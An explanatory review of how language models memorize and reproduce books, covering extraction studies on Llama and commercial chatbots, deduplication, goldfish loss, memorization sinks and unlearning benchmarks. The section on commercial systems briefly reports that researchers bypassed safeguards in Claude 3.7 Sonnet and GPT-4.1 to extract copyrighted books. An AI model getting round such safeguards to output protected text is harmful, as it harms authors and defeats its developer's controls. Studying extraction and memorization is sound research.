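High coverage doesn't mean a model can recite a book from beginning to end. In the sliding-window test, every prompt contains text from the book, so anyone using the test to recover a book would already need to have most of it. When a model instead continues from its own output, a single error can keep it from reproducing the rest of the book.

Cooper and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, where coverage at the 0.1% threshold is about 96.3%. They gave the model the first few words of the first chapter and generated the rest with beam search, feeding the model's output back as the next prompt. The only other text they supplied from the book was its chapter headings. The model produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The word-by-word similarity was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the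 differences were in formatting or in British and American spelling.

Another difference helps explain why the book is so well memorized. In the first chapter, the model's line about a flying motorcycle differs from the Books3 copy but matches editions printed before 2004, when the publisher changed the line to fix a plot inconsistency. The model must have learned at least this line from another source, so its training data probably includes more than one edition of the book.

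The same method worked on part of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Given the first sentence of one essay, "The Case for Reparations", the model reproduced roughly the first 68% of the essay almost word for word, about 10,000 words. Yet its coverage of the whole collection is only 14.26%. A figure for a whole book can hide a memorized essay, just as a figure for a corpus can hide a memorized book, so memorization should be measured for each work that someone owns or wants removed.

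The method failed on *Sandman Slim*. The model wrote a new story using some of the characters' names, then began to repeat itself. The recovery of *Harry Potter* is an extreme case that shows what is possible for a heavily memorized book, but not how often such recovery would happen.

### Commercial systems

Companies that sell access to their models usually keep the parameters private, so outsiders can prompt the models and read the replies but can't see the probabilities needed to compute coverage. Companies also train these models to behave as chatbots and may add filters that block copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models would still output long passages.

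In August and September 2025, researchers tried to extract 13 books from four systems. They chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. They gave each system a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue, and compared everything it produced with the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

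Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that appear in the output in long, nearly exact passages and in the right order. They calculate it as follows:

1. Find the stretches of words that are identical in the book and the output.
2. Join neighbouring stretches if no more than 2 words separate them, and discard any result with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining stretches across gaps of up to 10 words, and discard any result with fewer than 100 matching words.
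4. Divide the number of matching words left by the number of words in the book.

The 100-word minimum makes coincidence very unlikely, but it also excludes shorter passages that the system memorized. Recall is a harder test than coverage because the system gets no further help from the book after the opening. Recall also measures text that the system has produced, while coverage is calculated from what a model could produce.

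These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But recall was 10% or less in most of the experiments, even though the team had mostly picked books that were likely to be reproduced. As a negative control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, and no system could continue even its opening. Low recall can still represent a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% of the much longer *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words.

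These numbers don't support a ranking of the four systems, and Ahmed and colleagues explicitly decline to give one. Each figure comes from a single run, with settings tuned separately for each system. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two generation settings considerably changed the recall of *Harry Potter*. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% mainly reflects where it stopped. The team extracted more with a more intensive procedure that also used more of the original text, so the refusals had suppressed text that the model still encoded.

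The results also can't show how size affects recall, because the companies don't disclose how many parameters these models have. Even if they did, the four systems differ in training data, chatbot training and filters, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size. A large model with strict safeguards could easily show lower recall than a small one with none. The companies could measure the effect by running the sliding-window test on several sizes of the same model before adding any safeguards.

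Commercial systems also change quickly. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application, and on December 9 the team found that their procedure still worked on some of the four systems. Their figures are for particular 2025 versions, and a newer model from the same company could have memorized more or less of a book, or have better filters.

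## Reducing memorization during training

Besides filtering a model's output, a developer can make the model memorize less by changing the training corpus or how the model learns from it.

The most reliable way to prevent a model from memorizing a text is to leave it out of the training data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as described in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. They removed text from large websites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, including copies collected years earlier. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their non-English tokens. They also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. Leaving text out works equally well at any model size, but this method misses passages quoted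 on other sites.

### Removing duplicates

Models memorize repeated passages far more than rare ones, so the next step is to remove extra copies. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) developed two methods for this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. One, exact matching, finds every run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once and keeps only one copy. It finds these runs quickly by sorting all the positions in the corpus by the text that follows them, which puts repeated runs next to each other.

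Approximate matching compares whole documents. The similarity s of two documents is the number of five-token sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair would take too long, so a technique called MinHash reduces each document to a short signature and flags a pair with probability

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

This flags 99.5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, 30% of pairs at 0.7 and under 2% at 0.6. A slower comparison then checks the flagged pairs.

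Exact matching removed 7% of the tokens in C4, a large collection of web text, and 19% of those in a collection of news articles. Despite an earlier attempt to remove duplicates from C4, one 61-word sentence about wedding ideas still occurred 61,036 times. Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. When they used the original data, more than 1% of the tokens that a model generated without a prompt belonged to memorized passages. Deduplication reduced this share about tenfold, and the models predicted unseen text at least as well as before.

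Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that deduplication also makes prompted extraction less successful (cited in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025). Carlini and colleagues tested Lee's models for their work on the log-linear law. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the share they could extract was 1.2% with deduplication and 3.6% without. But passages with at least 408 original copies were significantly easier to extract than the rest, even after deduplication. Carlini and colleagues suggest that deduplication had missed some of the copies.

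Deduplication can easily miss some kinds of repetition. Many near-duplicates in C4 are computer-generated pages that differ only in names, places and dates. Exact matching misses a famous quotation shorter than 50 tokens, and approximate matching doesn't help if the pages that quote it are otherwise different. Developers also often deduplicate a corpus in pieces to save computation. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a dataset whose creators removed exact duplicates within separate parts of each web snapshot, so one copy can remain in every part.

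Larger models need fewer of these leftover copies to recall a passage verbatim. Xu and colleagues trained models on 83 billion tokens that included book passages inserted 1 to 128 times. Substantial verbatim recall began at about 64 copies for the 1-billion-parameter model, 32 for 3 billion and 16 for 8 billion. They extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three, though extending the trend as a power law gives about four. Three rough thresholds are too few for a precise forecast, and a larger corpus would also dilute the copies.

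### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Ordinary training uses every token in a passage. Goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, skips some of them:

1. The model reads the whole passage and computes a probability for each token, as usual.
2. For each token, a hash function turns the preceding h tokens into a number between 0 and 1. The same h tokens always give the same number.
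3. If the number is below 1/k, training ignores the model's prediction of that token.
4. The remaining predictions determine how the parameters change.

The loss is therefore

loss = −(1/M) × Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens),

where the sum covers only the M tokens that the rule keeps. The model still reads the hidden tokens as context for later ones, but it never practises predicting them. When it later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess each hidden token, and a wrong guess usually takes it off course.

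The rule for hiding tokens must be fixed. If training hid a random selection each time, a model trained on many copies of a passage would eventually learn every token. Using a hash of the preceding text to choose which tokens to hide leaves the same gaps in identical copies.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 256-token passage. If a model gives every token a probability of 99.9%, it reproduces the whole passage 77% of the time. If a third of the tokens are hidden and the model predicts each of those correctly 95% of the time, the figure falls to about 1%. For a 16-token passage, the figure falls only from 98% to 75%, so the method protects long passages much better than short ones.

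"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" tests whether excluding some tokens from the training loss reduces memorization. In the first test, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times each. With ordinary training, it memorized 84 of the articles verbatim. With a quarter of the tokens excluded, it memorized none. In a more realistic test, a model with 1.1 billion parameters was trained on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times. With a quarter or a third of the tokens excluded, its output was about as close to the original passages as that of a model that had never seen them. When a quarter were excluded, its first mistake fell on an excluded token 81% of the time, which is good evidence that the exclusions keep the model from reproducing the text.

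The main drawback is extra training. A developer who hides a quarter of the tokens has to process 26.7 billion to learn from 20 billion. The models trained this way did about as well as ordinary ones on standard benchmarks.

Unlike differentially private training, goldfish loss gives no guarantee. One membership inference test still identified more than 60% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of unseen ones. Beam search also recovered more text when fewer tokens were hidden.

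### Goldfish loss at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Xu and colleagues compared goldfish loss with ordinary training at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, hiding only 2% of tokens and using the preceding 50 tokens for the hash. They measured similarity with Rouge-L, the share of the original passage's tokens that also occur in the output in the same order, even if other tokens come between them. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. After training on 128 copies, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The goldfish models' scores still rose slightly with model size and the number of copies, so the protection was incomplete.

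The Apertus team used the same settings for both its models, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens. It added passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, to the training data up to 128 times. It then prompted the models with 50 to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. The similarity score stayed at about 0.18 for both models, regardless of the number of copies or the prompt length. For the 70-billion-parameter model with 500-token prompts, the score was 0.178 for passages that weren't in the training data and 0.188 for those that appeared 128 times.

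Under greedy decoding, the models often fell into repetitive loops, which could have lowered the scores artificially. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the larger model with sampling. Its output was about as varied as the original text, and the score was still only 0.180 after 128 copies.

This is encouraging, but goldfish loss may not fully explain it. With 2% of tokens hidden, the gaps are about 50 tokens apart on average, so a model that had memorized everything between them should often recite dozens of tokens before making a mistake. Yet the longest exact match averaged only about six tokens, even after 128 copies, compared with five for unseen passages. The models seem to have memorized very little of these passages, even between the gaps. Dilution is a likely reason, since the corpus was about 180 times as large as the one Xu and colleagues used. We can't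 separate the effects of dilution and goldfish loss without a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data with ordinary loss.

The test also did not measure some kinds of recall. Rouge-L would detect a near-verbatim copy in the output, but the team did not compute extraction probabilities, so the test could easily have missed a passage with a 1% chance of appearing. No passage was inserted more than 128 times.

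The model still memorized some texts with many more copies. Of 10,672 Gutenberg passages, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also appear across the web in slightly different formats. The Gutenberg copies had a line break about every 21 tokens, and a single extra or missing line break changes the hash, so a token hidden in one version was usually visible in another. Hans and colleagues recommend standardizing the text before hashing it. They hashed only the preceding 13 tokens, which makes the rule less sensitive to small differences, but if the hash uses too few tokens, the model may never learn the endings of some common phrases.

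### Storing memorized text in removable neurons

Another approach lets the model memorize repeated text, but in neurons that the developer can later remove. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried a strict separation, in which repeated passages updated one group of neurons and all other text updated the rest. The model predicted unseen text worse than a normally trained one, partly because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Removing the memorization neurons made its predictions even worse, because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

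One method trains most neurons on all the text and adds extra neurons called memorization sinks. Each passage has an identifier that activates its own small set of sinks every time the passage occurs. Training keeps reinforcing general patterns in the shared neurons because those patterns recur across many passages. Details of one passage tend to fade from the shared neurons while the model trains on others, but they survive in the passage's sinks, which are switched off for most other text. After training, the developer removes the sinks.

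Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Removing the sinks closed more than half of this gap. The models still predicted unseen text as well as ordinarily trained models did, and much better than models trained on deduplicated data.

Closing half the gap in loss between unseen and memorized stories could be enough to prevent verbatim output. If a model gives tokens in unseen stories a typical probability of 14% and tokens in memorized ones 99%, it would reproduce a memorized 50-token suffix about 61% of the time. Halfway between the two losses, the typical probability is about 37%, and the chance of producing the suffix is about 10⁻²². This calculation uses an average, so some passages could remain much easier to extract. The shared neurons also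 still encode something about the repeated stories, since the loss on those stories is still lower than on unseen ones.

The benefits grew with model size, but the models tested were far smaller than today's large models. The method also depends on recognizing copies of a passage so that they get the same identifier. It tolerated errors in up to 10% of identifiers, but near-duplicates are hard to find in a web-scale corpus, which is also why deduplication is incomplete.

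### Changing how the model sees a passage

Many developers train models to fill in missing text as well as continue it. In fill-in-the-middle training, software cuts a passage in two places and moves the middle part to the end, so the model predicts it from the text on both sides. If the cuts differ each time, repeated copies of a passage are no longer identical.

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, compared this with ordinary left-to-right training in models with 3 billion parameters, along with a smaller comparison at 1 billion. The 3-billion-parameter models trained on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times, and did almost equally well on standard benchmarks. With a 100-token prompt and a 32-token suffix, 2,230 passages passed the 0.1% extraction threshold after fill-in-the-middle training and 3,279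 after left-to-right training.

That is about a third fewer, but for the most repeated text, at 128 copies, the fill-in-the-middle model had more extractable passages than the left-to-right model. Left-to-right extraction levelled off as copies increased, while fill-in-the-middle extraction kept rising roughly linearly. The longer the suffix, the more copies it took for fill-in-the-middle extraction to overtake left-to-right. The method is therefore a poor defence for heavily copied text, which needs protection most.

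A passage's position in the training text also affects how closely a model reproduces it. Xu and colleagues put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before each repeated passage in training. After 128 copies, the similarity score of an 8-billion-parameter model was 0.18, compared with 0.97 when the passage came first. But the model had still learned a great deal about the passages, since its typical probability for each correct token rose from about 1% after one copy to 28% after 128. The reported tests prompted the model only with text from the passages. Adding unrelated text before the prompt, as in training, might recover more.

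### One passage with 500 copies

Suppose a corpus contains 500 copies of a 400-token passage. Of these, 440 are identical and the other 60 have small changes, such as different line breaks, so that none of them shares a run of 50 tokens with any other copy. Twenty of the changed copies are inside much longer pages, and the other 480 copies are on pages with little else. Suppose also, for the table, that approximate matching catches all the short pages and none of the long ones.

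| Copies | Original corpus | After exact matching | After both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, on short pages | 440 | 1 | 1 |
| Changed, on short pages | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Changed, inside long pages | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 61 | 21 |

Twenty-one copies could still be too many, because in the Hubble experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens began to reproduce passages that appeared 16 times in its training data. If the developer deduplicated 20 web snapshots separately, up to 40 copies of a passage could remain.

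If the developer skips deduplication and uses goldfish loss with the Apertus settings, the hidden tokens among the passage's first 50 vary from page to page, because their hashes depend partly on the text before the passage. Among the other 350, goldfish loss hides the same tokens in every identical copy, seven on average. It hides a different set in each changed copy, so a token hidden in the identical copies is visible in about 59 of the 60 changed ones, and the model can learn it from those.

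Using both measures doesn't solve this. After deduplication, each token is still visible in 20 or 21 of the remaining copies. With these settings, both methods depend on runs of 50 identical tokens, so a changed copy that escapes exact matching also escapes the fixed pattern of gaps.

If all 500 copies were identical, deduplication would leave one, which a model is unlikely to memorize. Goldfish loss alone would break up the full passage but leave shorter stretches that the model could still memorize. With 2% of tokens hidden, about 36% of 50-token suffixes would contain no hidden tokens, compared with fewer than one in a million with 25% hidden.

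### Evidence at 70 billion parameters or more

Developers commonly deduplicate the training data of models with hundreds of billions of parameters. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) lists GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) among the models whose developers removed near-duplicates. Deduplication is therefore practical for large models, but these examples don't show how much it reduces memorization.

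| Measure | Largest model compared with and without it | Evidence at 70 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | 1.5 billion | Widely used, but no controlled comparison in these works |
| Goldfish loss | 8 billion | Apertus 70B stayed at baseline up to 128 copies, with no ordinary model for comparison |
| Moving text deeper into the context | 8 billion | Not tested by Xu and colleagues |
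| Fill-in-the-middle training | 3 billion | Used in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but von Arx and Dieudonné did not test models of that size |
| Memorization sinks | 1.7 billion | Not tested by Ghosal and colleagues |

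## Removing memorized text after training

Deduplication, goldfish loss and memorization sinks only help if a developer uses them before or during training. Once a model has memorized a passage, the developer can rebuild the model without it (exact unlearning) or adjust the existing parameters (approximate unlearning). Rebuilding takes much more compute as models grow. It's less clear whether adjustment becomes less effective, because researchers have mostly tested it on small models and on text they had only just trained those models on.

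### Retraining without the text

A common estimate of the cost of training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change. The table applies this to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each processor.

| Parameters | Operations | Time on 1,000 processors |
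|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7 × 10²³ | 3 weeks |
| 70 billion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 months |

The compute needed to retrain a model on a fixed corpus grows in proportion to model size. If the developer instead uses 20 tokens per parameter, it grows with the square of model size, so a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute to retrain.

Retraining works for models of any size, but only if the developer finds every copy of the passage. Missed copies matter more for a large model, which needs fewer of them to memorize the text. Each later request also requires another full retraining. A developer could save money by collecting requests and retraining once a year, but the text would stay in the model until then.

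### Retraining only part of the system

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the corpus into shards, training a separate model on each and combining the models' predictions. To remove a passage, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contain it. Saving copies of each model during training shortens this further, because retraining can start from the last copy made before the passage appeared.

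*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps a single model and replays its training run. During training, the method logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and periodically saves the full state of the run. To remove a passage, the method returns to the last state saved before the passage first appeared and repeats the rest of the run, putting a zero-weight dummy example wherever the passage occurred.

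The replayed models matched separately run reference models bit for bit. The largest was Pythia 2.8B. Its logs took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one saved state. But removing a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183, because one of the removed examples appeared near the start of the run.

Both methods save little when a passage has many scattered copies. If m copies are at random positions, about m/(m + 1) of the run must be replayed on average. If the data is split into 20 shards, an average share of 1 − (19/20)^m of them contains at least one copy.

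| Copies | Share of 20 shards to retrain | Share of the run to replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 99.5% |

A developer could put all the copies in one shard, but would first have to find them. Each shard's model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. Qiu and colleagues observe in their survey of unlearning that work on sharding for language models mostly concerns fine-tuning an ordinary base model, and that nobody can apply sharding to a model that has already finished training.

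Replay has the same restriction, since it needs logs and saved states from the original run. Abdullah X tested it on short runs of further training, each on a single processor. The tests therefore don't show that a developer could reproduce a pretraining run spread over thousands of processors.

### Lowering the probability of a passage

Approximate methods usually fine-tune the existing model to reduce a combined loss:

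total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The retain loss penalizes changes in behaviour on the retain set, and λ sets its weight. Unlearning still takes more computation as models get larger, but it processes far fewer tokens than retraining. Retraining on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 million times as many operations as processing 10 million tokens of forget and retain data.

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses ordinary training on the forget set. If p(y | x) is the probability of passage y after prompt x, then

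gradient ascent loss = average of log p(y | x).

Gradient ascent can keep reducing its loss indefinitely because the loss has no lower limit. In ordinary training, the push to make a token with probability p more likely is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks as the model learns the token. Gradient ascent pushes the other way with the same factor, so the push grows as the token becomes less likely. It also acts on every token in the passage, including common words that the model needs elsewhere. If it runs too long, the model stops producing sensible text.

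Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the passage becomes less likely than it was under the original model, whose probability is p₀:

NPO loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and β controls how quickly the push fades. Suppose β is 0.1 and every token in a 50-token passage becomes half as likely. The push then falls to about 6% of its initial strength. For a 500-token passage, the same change per token practically turns the push off, even though the original tokens may still be the model's first choices.

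SimNPO removes this dependence on length by dividing by the number of tokens, |y|, and it doesn't need the original model for comparison. Leaving out an optional constant, its loss is

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−(β/|y|) × log p(y | x)).

Both methods specify only what should become less likely. A model can satisfy them by producing either a sensible alternative or nonsense, so both methods still depend on the retain loss to preserve the model's other abilities.

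Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If h(text) stands for the activations at a chosen layer, RMU minimizes

‖h(forget text) − v‖² + ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²,

where v is a fixed vector in a random direction and h₀ is the original model's activations. The first term scrambles the model's processing of the forget set, and the second keeps its processing of other text the same. RMU doesn't directly lower the probability of any particular sentence, so a model can still give answers that it should have forgotten.

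### Margin self-correction and its bound

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, introduced a method that acts only on tokens the model still strongly prefers. Before computing probabilities, a model gives each token a raw score z, called a logit. In its basic form, the method compares the original token's logit with those of its k strongest competitors, usually ten:

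margin = z(original token) − log Σ exp(z(competitor)).

A margin of zero means that the original token is as likely as these competitors combined. Training penalizes only tokens whose margin exceeds a limit. It stops when few enough tokens exceed that limit in a random sample of 8 to 16 passages from the forget set.

This condition bounds the probability of exact reproduction. For example, the original token might have at most half of the probability it shares with its competitors at 45 of the 50 positions in a suffix.

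1. Counting the rest of the vocabulary can only lower the original token's share, so each of the 45 tokens has a probability of at most 0.5.
2. Each of the other five has a probability of at most 1.
3. The probability of the whole suffix is the product of all 50, so it is at most 0.5⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Someone sampling from the model would need about 10¹⁴ tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the suffix. In general, if at least a share 1 − α of the suffix's T tokens each have a probability of at most ρ, the probability of the whole suffix is at most ρ^((1 − α)T), with the exponent rounded up.

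The bound applies to a passage only if that passage meets the condition, but the stopping rule checks an average across passages. In a sample of ten passages, one could remain completely intact while the average share of tokens over the limit was 10%, the tolerance used for books. The bound is also weak for short answers. The limits used for invented authors were looser (ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.475), and for a 20-token answer they guarantee only that the model reproduces it with probability at most 2%.

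Greedy decoding could also still reproduce the suffix, because a token with a probability of 0.45 satisfies the limit of 0.5 but can still be the most likely token.

### How TOFU and MUSE test removal

Researchers have tested most approximate methods on two benchmarks. *TOFU* (2024) uses 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. Because the authors are fictional, any knowledge of them must come from the fine-tuning.

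In TOFU, model utility measures what the unlearned model can still do, and forget quality measures how closely it resembles the retrained model. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which compares the probability a model assigns to wrong versions of an answer with the probability it assigns to the correct one. A statistical test compares the two models' truth ratios on the forget set, and a p-value below 0.05 means that the test detects a difference between the models.

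When the forget set was 5% or 10% of the data, the methods in *TOFU* achieved high forget quality only by making the model unusable. The newer methods also fail the forget-quality test. Di Gennaro and colleagues used seven methods to remove 10% of the data from Llama 2 7B, and every resulting model was statistically distinguishable from a retrained one. The highest p-value was 3 × 10⁻⁷, for margin self-correction, though a p-value doesn't measure how large the difference is.

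MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores verbatim recall by how much the model's output overlaps with the original text, and tests knowledge with questions. Di Gennaro and colleagues report these results for the books, using a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of removed text | Retained knowledge | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 | – |
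| Retrained without the text | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 290 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0 | 23.3 | 67.7 | 2,570 |
| SimNPO | 0 | 0 | 47.8 | 2,648 |
| RMU | 11.1 | 22.4 | 60.8 | 1,478 |
| Margin self-correction | 0.9 | 30.9 | 65.3 | 65 |

The retrained model scores 14.5 for verbatim recall because any fluent continuation shares some words with the original, so a score of zero isn't a closer match to retraining. The model unlearned with gradient ascent scores zero on both verbatim recall and retained knowledge, which means it has stopped working.

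Margin self-correction looks best here, but on the news articles its retained knowledge score fell from 54.9 to 23.1. NPO with a retain loss kept that score at 44.4 on the same articles, but its score for knowledge of the removed text was 51.8, well above the retrained model's 32.6. The best method depends on the text and on how much damage a developer will accept.

Wei and colleagues point out that both benchmarks are limited because they use fine-tuning to add the text that will be removed. People who ask a developer to remove their writing usually want it removed from a model that learned it during pretraining.

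### Distilling into a fresh model

Fine-tuning can remove knowledge from a model's behavior while leaving it encoded in the parameters. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this in models of about 100 million parameters that had learned both English and Korean. They trained one to match the outputs of a model that had never been trained on Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the other model learned it.

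A randomly initialized model trained to match the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the one that had never seen it. This suggests a compromise between fine-tuning and full retraining:

1. Use an approximate method to suppress the unwanted ability in the original model.
2. Create a new model with random parameters.
3. Train the new model to match the suppressed model's predictions on ordinary text.

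Distillation trains a new model (the student) to imitate the suppressed model (the teacher) without copying the parameters that still encode the unwanted ability. In some tests, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead of a completely random one:

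starting parameters = (1 − α) × suppressed parameters + α × β × random noise.

A higher α destroys more of the old parameters and takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, measured in training steps. But the teacher also has to process the text at each step, which adds about a third to the number of operations. The saving in compute could therefore be small or disappear, unless the developer was going to distil the model anyway, as many companies do to make cheaper versions.

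Distillation also requires less labeling, which could matter more for large models. Filtering requires the developer to find the unwanted text throughout the corpus, while distillation needed labels for only 0.01% of it. This would avoid much of the difficulty of deduplicating a passage that has hundreds of slightly different copies.

Nobody has shown that distilling a suppressed teacher into a student removes verbatim passages, since the experiments removed broad abilities such as Korean or multiplication. If the teacher still reproduces a passage in some contexts, the student could learn it. The largest model tested, Google's Gemma 2 2B, lost 4.9 percentage points on a general knowledge test. Lee and colleagues suggest this happened because they trained it too briefly.

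### Does greater size make removal harder?

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested this directly on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on TOFU, then removed 10% of the data with margin self-correction or SimNPO. Exact recall was the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one when they asked the original question. Paraphrased recall was the same overlap when they reworded the question. They fitted each score to

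score = constant × parameters^exponent.

| Score | Exponent | Change for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall before removal | 0.269 | 1.9 times |
| Paraphrased recall before removal | 0.111 | 1.3 times |
| Exact recall after removal | −0.004 to 0.018 | About level |
| Paraphrased recall after removal | −0.041 to 0.019 | About level |
| Retained ability after removal | 0.149 to 0.157 | 1.4 times |

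Larger models recalled more of the text before removal, but about the same amount afterwards. Recall after removal shows no clear trend with model size, so the fits are poor. Retained ability rises much more clearly with model size, and a straight line on logarithmic axes explains at least 96% of the variation.

This is encouraging for removing recently added text, but it doesn't show that larger models preserve their abilities better. They probably scored higher on the retained answers before removal too, since they learned those answers in the same fine-tuning. Even the growth in exact recall may not be entirely due to memorization. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.425 on these questions and the 0.5-billion model 0.198, although neither had seen the answers. After fine-tuning, the largest model scored close to the maximum, which limits how much growth the test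 could detect.

The scores also measure only what the model outputs. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) show why this matters in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They trained GPT-2-style models with 20 to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies, and gave some biographies ten times as much exposure as others. They then ran unlearning on questions about these people and tested the models both by asking the questions and by having them complete sentences from the biographies.

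The smallest model's accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies, but it could still complete about 20 percentage points more of the frequent ones. Models trained to answer "I don't know" could still complete more than 98% of the biographies in both groups. With gradient ascent and SimNPO, the gap between the two tests widened as models grew, because larger models withheld answers more reliably while retaining more of the biographies.

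This finding is compatible with the Qwen2.5 result because the two studies tested for forgotten answers differently. Di Gennaro and colleagues used only questions, either the original ones or rewordings. Krishnan and colleagues would also have concluded that unlearning worked at every size if they had used only questions. The difference appeared when they tested the same facts in another form. Their unlearning runs didn't include the biographies, though, so the experiment doesn't show that larger models would resist removal if a developer targeted the biographies directly.

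In another study of Qwen2.5, *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) did find that larger models kept more of the knowledge they were trained to forget. They tried to remove real-world knowledge that models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had learned in pretraining. For each target, they listed 50 related terms, had the model write several answers to each question, and rewarded answers that avoided the terms. The models' general ability held up. This study differed from Di Gennaro and colleagues' in both the unlearning method and the use of pretrained knowledge, so we can't tell which explains the different results.

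Results for models that process both images and text are also mixed. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), a model with 13 billion parameters lost less general ability than one with 7 billion as the forget set grew. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found no consistent benefit from size across model families. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey, concludes that reported results depend on how researchers choose the forget set, what they retain and how they test for recovery. A trend with model size on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

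### Text that a model learned from many copies

Krishnan and colleagues also tested OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, so they could count how often each fact occurs. They compared common and rare facts about capitals, books and other topics, with the common facts occurring at least 100 times as often. Rare facts were easier to remove. For common facts, the model often kept answering correctly. When it stopped answering correctly, it could still judge whether a given answer was true, and its score on that task stayed above 99% of the original value.

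Hubble's inserted passages allow a closer test for verbatim text. Wei and colleagues took book passages and biographies that each appeared 256 times in the training data of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. They used RMU and two newer methods to try to remove half of these texts from the model and keep the other half.

None of the three methods made the model behave as if it had never seen the removed half while leaving the other half intact; each weakened both. Using the passages meant to be kept as the retain set did not solve the problem, and two of the methods, including RMU, did worse.

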